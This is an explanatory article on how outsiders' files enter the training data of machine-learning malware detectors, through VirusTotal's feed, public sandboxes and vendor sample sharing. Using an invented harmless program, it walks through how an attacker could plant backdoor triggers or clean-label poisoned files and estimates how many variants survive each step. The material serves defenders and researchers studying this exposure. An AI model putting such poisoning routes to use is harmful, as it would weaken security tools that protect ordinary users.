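# How attacker-supplied files reach the training data of malware detectors

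## How a malware detector gets its training data

A malware detector is software that decides whether a file is malicious. Detectors long relied on rules that analysts wrote by hand, such as blocking any file that contains a sequence of bytes found in a known virus. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* (2021) recounts that malware authors responded by producing hundreds of thousands of slightly altered files a day, too many for hand-written rules to keep up with. Security companies therefore turned to machine learning. They collect a large number of files, label each one "malicious" or "clean", and run an algorithm that derives a decision rule from these examples. Such a rule can catch malicious files that nobody has seen before. The industry is still moving toward machine learning, according to *EMBER2024* (2025), a blog post by the American security company CrowdStrike.

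Many training examples come from outside the company, through public uploads, customers' machines and other vendors. People who write malware can put files into those channels too. Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model makes the errors an attacker wants. A detector's exposure to poisoning depends largely on what happens to a file after an outsider sends it and before a training algorithm reads it.

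### What the detector takes as input

Most learned detectors take as input a list of numbers computed from a file, not the file itself. These numbers are called static features because they can be computed without running the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public research dataset, reduces each Windows program to 2,568 numbers. These record the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, how random the content looks, which of 76 telltale strings appear, what the headers contain, who signed the code, and what errors a parser encounters when reading the file.

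Other detectors feed the raw bytes to a neural network, which finds the useful patterns itself. Still others use the file's behaviour. The vendor runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine for suspicious programs, and records which files it creates, which settings it changes and which servers it contacts. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) points out that static features dominate the first line of defence on customers' computers because they allow a verdict before the file runs.

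Commercial products combine all of these. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes how the antivirus program on a customer's machine first sent models in the cloud a short description of a suspicious file, including its size, randomness and number of sections. Less than a minute after first encountering the file, the program sent a copy to Microsoft, where heavier models analysed its full content and behaviour.

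The detector usually outputs a score, and the vendor chooses the cut-off above which a file is blocked. Vendors set it high because false positives, harmless files flagged as malicious, can do serious damage. A product that deletes a driver, for example, can stop a computer from working. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a new piece of ransomware that was allowed to run because a model put the probability that it was malicious at 81.6%, below the default blocking cut-off of 90%. A poisoner may therefore need to move a file's score by only a few points to change whether it is blocked.

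A malware detector scores files using patterns learned from its training data. Kaspersky gives the example of a training set in which every file over 10 megabytes happens to be malware. The algorithm will learn to use that pattern, and the finished detector will block large harmless programs. The pattern in this example is an accident of how the files were collected, but the algorithm can't distinguish it from one that somebody put there on purpose.

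### Why vendors keep retraining

Malware detectors lose accuracy as software changes, which researchers call concept drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) explains that malware changes as its writers fix bugs, add functions and disguise their work, and that even a new compiler or library can make the same malware look different. Kaspersky notes that thousands of companies also keep publishing harmless programs unlike anything in the training set, and the detector has to let these through. A vendor therefore needs a steady supply of new goodware (files known or assumed to be harmless) as well as new malware.

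A detector's accuracy takes time to decay. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on a year of files and tested it on the following twelve weeks, where it caught 94.5% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of clean files. It did worse on malware families absent from the training data, scoring 0.90 on a summary measure where 1 is perfect, against more than 0.99 for a comparable model on the ordinary test. Some of that gap comes from the imbalance in the test, which had 2,709 malicious files among 303,000 harmless ones, but they still conclude that detection is weaker on new families.

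*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies over 400 experiments: never retrain, retrain on a schedule, or retrain when a statistical alarm signals drift. Retraining on the alarm was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule. In the usual routine, according to *Trident* (2026), experts label new samples, add them to the training set and retrain the model. A vendor therefore cannot protect itself by freezing a training set it trusts, because the detector needs retraining to stay accurate, and each round brings in new files from outside.

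### Received, kept, trained on

A vendor might not keep every file it receives. The files it collects and keeps form its corpus, and each version of a detector learns from a labelled part of that corpus, called a training set. An attacker can therefore get ten thousand files into the corpus without changing any detector, if none of those files are included in a training set.

Kaspersky collects far more files than it uses to train its models. In a 2025 brochure, it reported that it analyses millions of samples a day and discovers more than 467,000 new threats among them. Its collection held over 2.1 billion malicious samples, twice as many as five years before. But the decision-tree models in its products train on "millions of carefully picked training examples", and only the heavy models that stay in its laboratory train on hundreds of millions. A training set of ten million files, for example,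 would equal less than half a percent of the malicious collection.

Vendors select which files in their corpus to train on. *Sample and Event Corpus Curation with Reinforcement Learning* (Clark and Korn, 2026), a CrowdStrike patent application, describes software that learns which files to pick from a larger set to make a training dataset. CrowdStrike has also written about deliberately adding valuable samples from classes of file that are underrepresented in its corpus. Most files planted by an attacker will never be used for training, but an unusual one may have a better chance of being selected than a typical file. A file that isn't selected stays in the corpus and is available for training the next version of the detector.

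### A vendor's pipeline in 2013 and in 2026

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how Microsoft processed incoming files at the time. A current example is Predictive Alin AI, a detector from OPSWAT, which sells file-scanning systems to businesses. OPSWAT announced the detector in April 2026 and released version 3.6.0 on 30 September (*Predictive Alin AI release notes*, 2026). OPSWAT's *Continuous Threat Intelligence Pipeline* describes how the company trains the detector.

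| Stage | Microsoft in 2013 (Batchelder and Jia) | Predictive Alin AI in 2026 (OPSWAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Samples and telemetry from customers and other companies, automatic and on demand | Malicious and clean samples from threat intelligence, research and controlled repositories |
| Storage | A large store of samples | Hashing, removal of duplicates, validation |
| Analysis | Static and dynamic analysis, other vendors' verdicts, patterns from human analysts | Static traits, sandbox results, consensus of malware verdicts, historical signals |
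| Classification | Automatic verdict and malware family, drawing on the file's reputation | Labels built from several kinds of evidence |
| Product | Signatures, and verdicts for cloud protection | A trained model |
| Check before release | Signature validation, large lists of clean files | Held-out test files and false-positive benchmarks |
| After release | Telemetry monitoring for false positives and unknown files, requests for more samples | Monitoring for drift, fresh data and models |

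(Telemetry is the data that security software on customers' machines sends to its vendor.)

The pipelines in the two columns are similar despite being thirteen years apart, and they differ most in what they produce. Microsoft's automatic verdict on a file could lead to a signature, which the company could find and withdraw if it was bad. In the newer pipeline, the verdict becomes one of a great many labels, and removing its influence from a finished model generally requires retraining it.

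OPSWAT calls its training sources trusted and curated but doesn't say how much of the material originally came from outsiders. Some of it probably did, since Help Net Security's *OPSWAT adds predictive AI engine to MetaDefender for pre-execution threat detection* lists telemetry from the company's own analysis product, MetaDefender Aether, among the sources.

The analysis stage is changing again. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) announced an agent, built on large language models, that analyzes a program function by function and decides whether it is malicious without prior labels. Microsoft reports that in early tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files the agent flagged were malicious, and it flagged 83% of all the malicious files. A vendor with such a tool could depend less on other vendors' verdicts, which Microsoft used in its own analysis in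 2013.

### Five steps from an outsider to a training set

An outsider's file has to get through submission, retention, redistribution, labelling and selection before any vendor trains on it. PageFold, an invented example, is a harmless program that turns scanned pages into PDF files. It has an unusual pattern in its structure, and its author wants one particular vendor to train on the program.

The author can easily submit PageFold by uploading it to a multi-scanner, a service such as VirusTotal that runs a file through many antivirus engines and shares the file and the results. Customers' computers are another intake channel, meaning a route by which outside files enter a vendor's collection. Microsoft recommends that users of its antivirus leave sample submission on, because without it the company can analyse only a file's metadata.

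The service then decides whether to keep the file. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, to check whether it already holds the same file. PageFold is new, so the service keeps it. If the author had uploaded a thousand identical copies, the service would have kept only one.

The vendor the author is targeting still does not have the file. It receives the file through redistribution, either from the multi-scanner's feed or from another vendor. In 2013, Batchelder and Jia described how vendors give samples to aggregators, which pass them on to vendors and to the laboratories that test antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues note that large companies also exchange files under sharing agreements. A vendor that collects PageFold directly skips this step. Of the five steps, redistribution helps the author most, because a single upload can end up in many corpora.

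Then the vendor needs a label. The antivirus engines find nothing wrong, and in the sandbox a PDF converter converts pages, so PageFold gets the label "clean", which is correct. Human analysts may never see it. In the system that Kaspersky described in 2021, software sorts incoming files into groups of similar ones, and where a group already contains a file with a known verdict, that verdict can often extend to the rest. Analysts deal mostly with the groups in which everything is unknown. (Labelling can also come before redistribution, since a multi-scanner's verdicts travel with the file.)

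The last step is selection, when the vendor assembles a training set for its next version. It may decide that it already has plenty of PDF converters. It may also clean the data first. CrowdStrike's *From Data to Deployment* describes automatic checks for conflicting labels in the training corpus, followed by expert review. If PageFold gets through, it is one example among millions, and its author will need many more like it. If the author makes 1,000 distinct variants and half survive each of the four steps after submission, about 62 reach the training set.

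### What a poisoner might want

PageFold does no harm to anyone who runs it. Its purpose is to plant a backdoor in the detector, a learned association that makes the model misjudge any file carrying a chosen pattern. Severi and colleagues studied this kind of attack. If enough clean files in the training set share the pattern, the detector learns to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless, and the attacker later adds it to real malware. A detector trained on untouched data would flag that malware, but the backdoored one labels it clean. Ordinary tests miss the problem because the two detectors agree on ordinary files.

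PageFold is also a case of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labelling and the planted files are correctly labelled. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses malware as an example because anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but the labels come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

An attacker may have the narrower aim of getting a single piece of malware past the detector. Another may want the detector to block a particular harmless file, so that, for example, a rival's accounting program stops installing on customers' machines. Batchelder and Jia warned of such targeted false positives in 2013, when Microsoft was already receiving crafted files.

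In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted files could make detectors misjudge 30 malicious and 30 harmless targets. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the detector but can cause antivirus engines to mislabel the planted files. Eight learned detectors misjudged 92% of the targets on average, with planted files making up only 0.06% of the training data per target. But the researchers put the planted files into the training data themselves, so the result holds for an attacker whose files have already been retained, redistributed and selected for training.

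The last aim is to make the detector worse in general. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) added malware labelled "clean" to a training set until it made up 2.85% of the data. The share of malware that the detector caught fell from about 95% to 86%. Performance held steady when the same kind of files carried correct labels, so the wrong labels caused the harm. The retrained detector still ranked files from harmless to malicious almost as well as before, but its cut-off for calling a file malicious had risen, which let more malware through and also reduced false positives. A vendor could probably recover much of the loss by resetting the cut-off.

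General damage is also the easiest kind to notice. According to NIST, it usually shows up in standard performance measures, while attacks on chosen files are notoriously hard to defend against. Consistent with this, overall performance on untouched files dropped by at most 0.15 percentage points in experiments by Yang and colleagues, a change that could easily pass a check before release.

### Poisoning and evasion

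Most research on attacking malware detectors concerns evasion rather than poisoning. In evasion, the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and modifies only the file being scanned, trying different versions until one gets through. In poisoning, the attacker changes the vendor's training data, then waits for the vendor to retrain the detector and release the new version to customers. According to NIST, a backdoor attack requires both kinds of change. The attacker plants files containing a pattern in the training data and later uses a malicious file that carries the same pattern.

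Evasion is quicker and does not depend on any of the five steps, so an attacker with one file to deliver has little reason to try anything else. Severi and colleagues see a backdoor as attractive because it can be reused. It takes more work at the start, but the same pattern can then hide many different pieces of malware from more than one vendor's detector.

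## Public uploads to multi-scanners and sandboxes

Public upload services are the easiest intake channel for an outsider to use, because anyone can submit a file. Paying subscribers, including security vendors, can then download it. The most popular service is VirusTotal, a multi-scanner that Google bought in 2012. Public sandboxes and malware repositories work in much the same way on a smaller scale.

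### What VirusTotal keeps and passes on

A user can send VirusTotal a file through its website, a desktop program, a browser extension or an API for automated submissions. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service checks submissions with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, along with many other analysis tools. It shows the basic results to the uploader and shares them with the companies whose scanners took part. Premium customers may also get the file itself.

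Each analysis produces a report. According to *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), the report includes the file's hashes and size, the names people submitted it under, details of any digital signature, the time VirusTotal first received it, and the engines' verdicts. VirusTotal also keeps the files, and by the time of that study it had collected more than 2.4 billion of them since 2004. Its *Terms of Service* (2021) stated that it generally wouldn't remove contributed samples unless they were illegal, violated someone's rights or otherwise broke the terms.

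Subscribers can license the file feed. An older documentation page, VirusTotal's */file/feed*, describes it as a live feed of "absolutely all uploaded files". The feed now comes in one-minute batches, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Get a per-minute file feed batch*. Each batch becomes available after an hour and stays up for seven days. Every line in a batch is a report on one file and includes a download link. A vendor could therefore have a copy of PageFold little more than an hour after its author uploaded it.

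Some subscribers don't download every file. Van Liebergen and colleagues saved only the reports because they didn't have room for the files, and they doubted they could keep storing even the reports in full. A large vendor has more storage, but it has the same reason to download selectively.

### Who may upload, and who may download

VirusTotal's 2021 terms required users to be at least 18. Users needed an account only for certain functions, such as taking part in the site's community, and the only identity check in the terms was a promise to give accurate registration details. The free API requires an account. VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API* limits each account to 500 requests a day and four a minute, and forbids registering several accounts to get around these limits. One free account could therefore add at most 500 files a day through the API, even if every request delivered a new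 file.

Other VirusTotal rules encourage uploads. Businesses may use its free API only in workflows that contribute new files. According to *About VirusTotal*, a page by the security software maker Wazuh, VirusTotal has rewarded people who send it files from honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks) with a higher request quota. Some organisations have set up automatic uploads, and ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* warns them that every premium customer can then access their files. If VirusTotal shut out unknown uploaders, it would lose much of what its subscribers pay for.

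The 2021 terms prohibited some uses close to poisoning. Users could not use the service to "discredit, or bait any actor in the anti-malware space", or to prove or disprove a concept at others' expense. Criminals would ignore such a rule, but university researchers could not easily do so, which may be one reason experimenters such as Yang and colleagues put poisoned files directly into their own training set.

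The main safeguard against large numbers of planted files is an identifier for each submitter. According to its *Privacy Policy*, VirusTotal attaches a non-personal identifier to each sample and shares it in ciphered form, partly to make it harder for attackers to use the service to improve or hide their malware. In a brochure for the file feed, VirusTotal (2021) suggests that subscribers record which uploads share an identifier, so that one suspicious file leads them to the rest. Such a record could also link a thousand variants of PageFold uploaded from one account, but it would not reveal who sent them, and it would help only the subscribers who check it.

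Some analysts already filter uploads by where they come from. In a post with the security company Acronis, VirusTotal (2025) published a search rule for documents used by SideWinder, a hacking group that targets South Asian governments. The rule excludes every file submitted from China because of "spam submissions" of related documents, according to a note in the rule. Whatever their purpose, large numbers of similar files already reach VirusTotal. The filter is crude because it discards a whole country's uploads.

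Far fewer users can download files than can upload them. Under the tiers VirusTotal (2025) announced in *Simpler Access for a Stronger VirusTotal*, free users can scan files but not download them. Small teams can download files under a non-commercial plan that starts at $5,000 a year, and large organisations pay according to their size and how much they contribute. Companies that supply detection engines have their own tier, which includes a free feed of "blindspots", presumably threats their engines missed. VirusTotal excludes security vendors that contribute no detections from every tier. That policy goes back to 2016, when The Star's *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016) reported that young security companies were losing access because they hadn't been sharing their own analysis.

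The companies best placed to receive an outsider's file are the ones that build malware detectors. VirusTotal's terms allow enterprise customers to use samples to research and improve their security products, including products they sell. Under the 2021 brochure, subscribers should not use verdicts to train models that compete with the vendors who supplied them, but this restriction does not cover the files themselves. Not all subscribers are vendors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, publishes a tool that loads VirusTotal's submission feeds and downloads files in bulk.

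### One year of the file feed

Van Liebergen and colleagues give the most detailed public account of the feed's contents. Between December 21, 2020 and December 20, 2021, they collected 328 million reports on 235 million different files, 89% of which were new to VirusTotal. For the first eleven months they kept only reports in which at least one engine had detected the file, but in the last month they kept all reports, so the figures for total volume come from that month.

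On an average day in that month, the feed delivered 1.68 million reports on 1.49 million different files. About 1.03 million of those files were new to VirusTotal. When a new file arrived, no engine detected it in 53% of cases, and at least four engines did in 41%. (Elsewhere the study puts the share of reports without any detection at 85%, but this can't be right if, as it also states, at least four engines detected 14.8 million of the month's 39.8 million files.)

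PageFold would therefore be one of roughly half a million new files a day that no engine detects, so a clean result wouldn't make it stand out. A missing signature wouldn't either, since fewer than 4% of the Windows programs in the feed were signed. Some of the undetected files are malware that the engines don't detect yet. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 600,000 files, or 0.3% of the new ones, that no engine detected at first and at least four engines detected later. Half of these changed status within a week. The true number is probably higher, because most files in the study had only one report, so any later detection would not appear in the data.

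Two of the study's authors worked at Norton's research group, and the team could compare the feed with telemetry from tens of millions of Windows computers running a large vendor's antivirus program. The volume comparison covers the last month.

| | VirusTotal's file feed | Vendor's telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Different files seen | 39.8 million | 686.5 million |
| Files detected as malicious | 14.8 million (by at least four engines) | 1.9 million (by the vendor's own engine) |
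| Share detected | 37% | 0.3% |
| What the subscriber or vendor receives | Reports, with files to download | Data about files, without the files |

The telemetry covered 17 times as many files as the feed but contained only about an eighth as much detected malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues offer two explanations. Most files on customers' machines are harmless and rare, often present on a single computer. People also tend to upload files they already find suspicious and avoid uploading harmless ones that might contain private data. The two malware counts aren't strictly comparable, because one depends on several engines and the other on a single engine, and the feed also includes non-Windows files. But a gap this wide would probably remain in a stricter comparison.

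The feed and customers' computers also differed in the kinds of malware found on them. The largest malware family in the feed, Berbew, accounted for 19.4 million files over the year, and viruses and worms that constantly produce altered copies of themselves dominated the top of the list. On customers' computers, the ten most widespread families were all potentially unwanted programs, such as software that bundles advertising with a download. The two top-ten lists had no family in common, and eight of the feed's ten largest families each affected fewer than 2,000 devices. A family's size in the feed depends mostly on how many distinct files it generates and how often people submit them, and an outsider can influence both. A vendor therefore has good reason to select its training samples, since drawing them from the feed at random would give it a distorted picture of what its customers face.

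The vendor would have trouble doing without the feed, though, because the feed and the vendor's own telemetry each cover only a small part of all malware. Of the files in the feed that at least one engine detected, only 1.8% also appeared in the telemetry. The vendor also detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in the feed during the year. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a million of these in VirusTotal, which had no record of 89%. New malicious files that appeared in both places usually reached customers' machines first, by a median of 4.4 hours, but VirusTotal received 39% of them first.

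The study also tested a way to group files at this scale with little compute. Grouping all 235 million files by a single shared property, such as a structural fingerprint that VirusTotal computes, took 15 hours. It turned up 190,000 files with no detections in groups where most other files were malicious. The same technique could put structurally similar variants of PageFold into one group, and a vendor that trained on only a few files from each group would discard most of the variants.

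### Volume today, and why the type of file matters

Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) report in *Reversing at Scale* that VirusTotal now receives "more than two million samples a day". This figure doesn't separate new files from repeats, so it is best compared with the 1.5 to 1.7 million daily files and reports of late 2021. It isn't firm evidence of growth, because VirusTotal's own statistics already showed more than two million daily submissions when van Liebergen and colleagues wrote. If the proportion of new files is the same as it was then, between 1.2 and 1.4 million new files arrive each day.

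Five hundred uploads from one free API account would make up about 0.05% of a day's new files at the 2021 rate, but they could be a much larger share of a less common file type, and vendors usually train separate detectors for different file types. Windows programs made up 66% of the files that van Liebergen and colleagues collected, Android apps 3.4% and programs for Apple's systems less than 0.2%. On Saturday, October 18, 2025, Quintero and colleagues counted 9,981 Apple programs that were new to VirusTotal. Five hundred files would have equalled 5% of that total, though weekdays may bring more new programs. Antivirus engines flagged only 67 of the 9,981 as malicious.

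Quintero and colleagues were testing Code Insight, VirusTotal's tool for analysing files with a large language model. It classified 164 of those programs as malicious, including nearly 100 that the engines had missed, and helped expose 30 false positives from Microsoft's engine. They write that, until recently, human analysts took apart fewer than 1% of new files. VirusTotal eventually aims to have the model examine every file that arrives, which should make it harder for undetected malware to pass as clean. It would offer less protection against PageFold, which careful analysis would correctly show to be harmless.

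### Public sandboxes and malware repositories

Public sandboxes such as Hybrid Analysis, ANY.RUN and Triage also take files from strangers. Triage, which belongs to the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, has offered individuals free accounts with unlimited uploads if the results are public and the use is non-commercial, according to its sign-up page, *Account type*. A "fair use" policy applies to all accounts, and researchers can also get API access.

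A sandbox can publish its report on a file without sharing the file itself. OPSWAT's *Upload functions (detailed)* describes a setting in the company's Filescan sandbox that lets uploaders stop other users from getting the file, while the report, including screenshots and extracted text, stays open to everyone. OPSWAT could still hold a copy, and because it trains its own detector, the file might reach a training set without passing through any other company.

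These services handle far fewer files than VirusTotal. OPSWAT's *Malware Complexity Surges 127% in Six Months* (2025) draws on 890,000 sandbox scans over twelve months. That is about 2,400 a day, roughly a thousandth of VirusTotal's daily intake.

Malware repositories store files for others to download and do little or no analysis. MalwareBazaar and MalShare are well-known examples. In September 2026, MalShare's *Platform Statistics* showed 75,093 registered users and 10.8 million files, collected over almost thirteen years. VirusTotal received about as many new files every eleven days in late 2021. MalShare's users do download files, however, and made about 220,000 download requests in the 30 days before those statistics were recorded. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that such repositories have looser download requirements than VirusTotal, which makes them useful to researchers and small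 companies without an expensive subscription.

Vendors have reason to suspect any file that comes from a malware repository. That suspicion would help a poisoner who wants a rival's harmless program to count as malicious, but it would hinder PageFold's author, who needs PageFold to count as clean.

### Malware authors already upload

Some malware writers test their programs on these services. Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a Haystack*, looked for such test uploads among 32 million submissions to Anubis, a public sandbox, between 2006 and 2013. They set aside bulk submissions from companies and researchers, and then every file that had reached the antivirus company Symantec or VirusTotal before it reached Anubis. They dropped programs with compressed or disguised code because they could not have checked their findings on those by hand. This left about 122,000 files.

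Next they grouped nearly identical files that had arrived within a week of one another, as successive drafts of one program would. They labelled 157 of these groups by hand and trained a classifier to recognise those containing malware or other suspicious software under development. In cross-validation, it detected 97.4% of the development cases, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. It flagged 3,038 groups in the full set, and they found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

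One group contains three versions of a Trojan, a malicious program that poses as something useful. All three were submitted within 15 minutes, each less than a minute after it was compiled, so the sender was almost certainly the Trojan's author. The second version added a timing test that recognised Anubis by its slowness and made the program quit, and the third adjusted the test's threshold.

In the better-known part of the same study, Graziano and colleagues searched Anubis for 1,271 known files from twelve famous campaigns of targeted attacks. In every campaign, somebody had submitted at least one file before the public learned of the attack. The lead was one month for Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and 44 months for Regin, a spying tool. A file can therefore sit in a public collection for years before anyone recognises it as part of an attack. But the finding doesn't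 show that the attackers uploaded the files, because all of them were already circulating when they reached Anubis, and several came from large American universities, possibly through automatic monitoring of their networks.

VirusTotal shows signs of the same habit. About 9% of the Android apps in the feed had no signature. Android refuses to install unsigned apps, and van Liebergen and colleagues suggest that these were still in development. Many of them may have been harmless. More recently, researchers came across Kitty Stealer on VirusTotal. It steals browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs, and Objective-See, a group that studies Mac malware, writes that it appeared unfinished at the time.

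The malware developers in these cases seem to have wanted to avoid detection, and nothing suggests that they meant to influence anyone's training data. Still, they used the upload channel repeatedly, and nobody at Anubis acted on the pattern until researchers looked for it in old records.

### Submissions that add no new file

Uploading a file to one of these services doesn't always make it available to detector vendors. VirusTotal, for instance, sells private scans. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* says that files sent this way stay out of the main collection, aren't shared outside the customer's organisation, and are usually deleted after 24 hours. They also get no antivirus verdicts. A private scan therefore adds nothing to any vendor's training set unless somebody also uploads the same file publicly.

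A hash lookup sends VirusTotal only a file's fingerprint, not the file itself. *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop* (2026) describes two experimental plug-ins that check files for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. One looks up the agent's instruction files by hash alone, to keep private prompts from leaking. The other automatically uploads compiled programs in full so that others can analyse them, but never uploads scripts or plain text. If such tools spread, a program that an attacker gets an agent to save could reach VirusTotal without the attacker uploading it.

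Re-uploading a file doesn't enlarge VirusTotal's collection, but the feed may carry a new report on it. Re-uploads and requests to rescan old files explain why van Liebergen and colleagues collected 93 million more reports than files. Each report in the feed includes a download link, so a re-upload can put an old file into the corpus of a vendor that missed it the first time or had no subscription then. Google Threat Intelligence omits the submitter's identifier when a file is re-uploaded through the website too soon after an earlier submission to trigger a new analysis.

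## How vendors pass samples to one another

Security companies compete for customers but share much of what they learn about suspicious files. A company can share the file itself, indicators drawn from it (such as its hash or the domains it contacts), or only its verdict that the file is malicious or clean.

An attacker's bytes enter another company's corpus only through the file itself. A detector can't learn a program's structure from a hash, although a vendor that receives an interesting hash may fetch the file from a service that has it. A verdict doesn't add a file either, but it can change the label on one the vendor already holds. PageFold's author needs companies to share the program itself, preferably without a "malicious" verdict attached.

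### From private swaps to a feed of everything

*samples.malware.org* (Ford, Walsh and Allen, 2008) traces the exchange of samples back to the malware collections of the mid-1990s, when size mattered more than quality. Interest faded, then returned around 2002 as Trojans and spyware spread and vendors wanted the exact file that a customer had. Ford and colleagues explain that the industry rarely discussed the practice in public because talk of trading samples sounded too much like what malware writers do. In 2010, the programme for a workshop held by CARO, a group of antivirus researchers, still marked the slides for a talk on sample sharing "not public" (CARO, 2010).

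In a 2006 talk, the internet engineer Vixie argued that sharing malware was more valuable than hoarding it, and proposed a repository that would accept uploads but let only certain classes of user download samples. VirusTotal, which had opened to the public in 2004, came to work in much the same way.

At first VirusTotal forwarded files selectively. *Large scale malware collection*, by Canto, Dacier and colleagues, describes VirusTotal's rules as of 2008. A vendor received a file if its own engine had missed it and at least one other engine had detected it, or if its own engine had caught it only with a generic pattern or a rule of thumb. Some vendors set stricter conditions, such as detection by a minimum number of engines or by every engine on a chosen list. Even so, some vendors received up to 10,000 files a day, when the service was scanning almost a million a month.

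Those rules would have stopped PageFold, since no engine detects it, but today's full feed would deliver it. Even in 2008, a harmless file that looked malicious could spread more easily. If one engine detected it by mistake, it could reach every vendor that followed the standard rules and had not detected it. That year, Ford and colleagues warned of a "clean sample glut". Their example was a copy of Notepad, the Windows text editor, wrapped in a tool that disguises a program's code. They expected such a file to end up in vendors' analysis queues, especially once somebody decided to detect it.

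Vendors also sent files directly to one another. In *What a waste* (2007), Telafici and Gryaznov analysed every sample their employer, the antivirus company McAfee, had ever received. They concluded that vendors were overloading their own systems by "sending the same samples to each other over and over again". In 2010, Gryaznov described a "huge percentage of duplications" in the shared collections, and clean files were among the most circulated.

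Repeated deliveries make a planted file more likely to reach a corpus, though they don't put extra copies of it there. A vendor that misses the file in one feed may get it from a partner a week later.

### Tracing a program from company to company

The early accounts came from people inside the industry and gave few details of who passed what to whom. In February 2026, Galloway, Chang and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented measurements from outside the industry in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They wrote programs that report back whenever somebody runs them, and submitted a different one to each of 30 vendors. The vendors were antivirus companies, sandboxes and threat-intelligence platforms, which collect and redistribute data about threats, as VirusTotal and MalwareBazaar do.

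The programs imitated a keylogger, a spying tool that records what a person types, but they were harmless and neither stored nor sent any keystrokes. Galloway and colleagues made them look suspicious because they assumed that vendors mostly share files they consider threats.

When somebody runs one of these programs, it creates a random identifier for that run and a rough fingerprint of the machine, based on the manufacturer, amount of memory and operating system installation date. It then contacts a web address that contains the identifier and the fingerprint, on a domain that the researchers control. Finally, it saves a slightly altered copy of itself on the machine, without running it, and includes its own identifier in the copy. If anyone runs the copy, it contacts an address that contains its parent's identifier as well as its own, and saves another copy. The process stops after five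 generations.

Each address therefore records the path that a program has taken. In one example from the study, a platform ran the original program, which left a copy on the platform's machine. Some machines in Germany, to which the researchers had sent nothing, then ran that copy. It must have travelled there from the platform, either directly or through somebody who didn't run it. Running it in Germany created another copy, which the platform later ran, so samples travelled in both directions.

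The researchers still had to work out who owned each machine. Twelve of the services published reports of the program's behaviour, including the address it contacted, which tied those runs to a vendor with certainty. Two doctoral students labelled more runs by hand, and together these methods covered 55% of all runs. An algorithm grouped the rest by similarities in the machines and their networks. This produced 62 groups, 19 belonging to known vendors and 43 to parties that had received nothing from the researchers. The true number of companies is probably lower, because the algorithm sometimes split one vendor into several groups but, in the researchers' checks, never merged two vendors into one.

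### A few companies do most of the sharing

Vendors ran 20 of the 30 programs, almost always within half an hour of the upload. The researchers recorded 1,033 runs, including runs of the copies, and six uploads produced 1,009 of them. The researchers withheld the vendors' names, so the table identifies vendors by number.

| Where the researchers uploaded | Runs that followed | Other parties it shared with |
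|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 507 | 37 |
| Platform 2 | 235 | 15 |
| Sandbox 1 | 102 | 17 |
| Antivirus company 1 | 84 | 14 |
| Platform 3 | 45 | 16 |
| Antivirus company 2 | 36 | 0 |

Recipients passed programs on to other parties after 16% of submissions. Most vendors kept what they received, but one upload to Platform 1 led to hundreds of runs, so how far a file spreads depends heavily on where an outsider uploads it.

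Galloway and colleagues identify four vendors as central to the exchange. Three of them, Platform 3, Sandbox 1 and Antivirus company 1, received programs from others and passed programs on. The fourth, Platform 1, counts as central because it runs a public feed built from other people's contributions. Platform 2 never ran the program it received, but the program was then run 235 times elsewhere, so a company can spread a file widely without examining it.

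In slides for their talk, Galloway and colleagues report that five of nine antivirus companies received programs from platforms. Only one shared any, regularly resubmitting programs to Platform 3. A vendor that closes its own upload page can therefore still receive strangers' files through these platforms.

Vendors shared domains much more widely than they shared programs. Several antivirus companies and sandboxes passed on no files but did share domains that the programs had contacted. In extreme cases, a single domain received more than 100 lookups a day during its first week, over 20 times the number of runs in the same period. This suggests that much of the traffic between vendors carries no file, and so cannot put a planted program into anyone's training set. The number of lookups may overstate how many companies had the domain, because one company can easily look it up many times.

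Files also moved at very different speeds. The first runs typically came within five minutes of an upload, but new parties kept appearing for up to four weeks. Platform 3 took about an hour to pass programs on, and Antivirus company 1 took about two days. Around half of all runs happened after the third day, mainly because companies kept resubmitting programs to the central vendors. Such delays are a problem for customers waiting for protection, but they matter much less to a poisoner, who has to wait for the vendor to retrain its detector anyway.

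Most malware writers would rather prevent this exchange. Their malware can check for an internet address that sandboxes use and stop running if it finds one, leaving the sandbox with little to report. Galloway and colleagues searched 90 days of VirusTotal uploads for files containing addresses that they had seen sandboxes use, and found 874 such files. In a simulation based on a public list of sandbox addresses, checking for these addresses cut the number of vendors that received indicators by up to a quarter. A poisoner, by contrast, wants the file to be shared, because each company that passes it on may bring it closer to the intended training set.

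### Forty engines against WinRAR

The study also found that 31 to 35 of 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the plain test program, depending on the upload. Those detections are defensible, because the program imitated a keylogger and copied itself.

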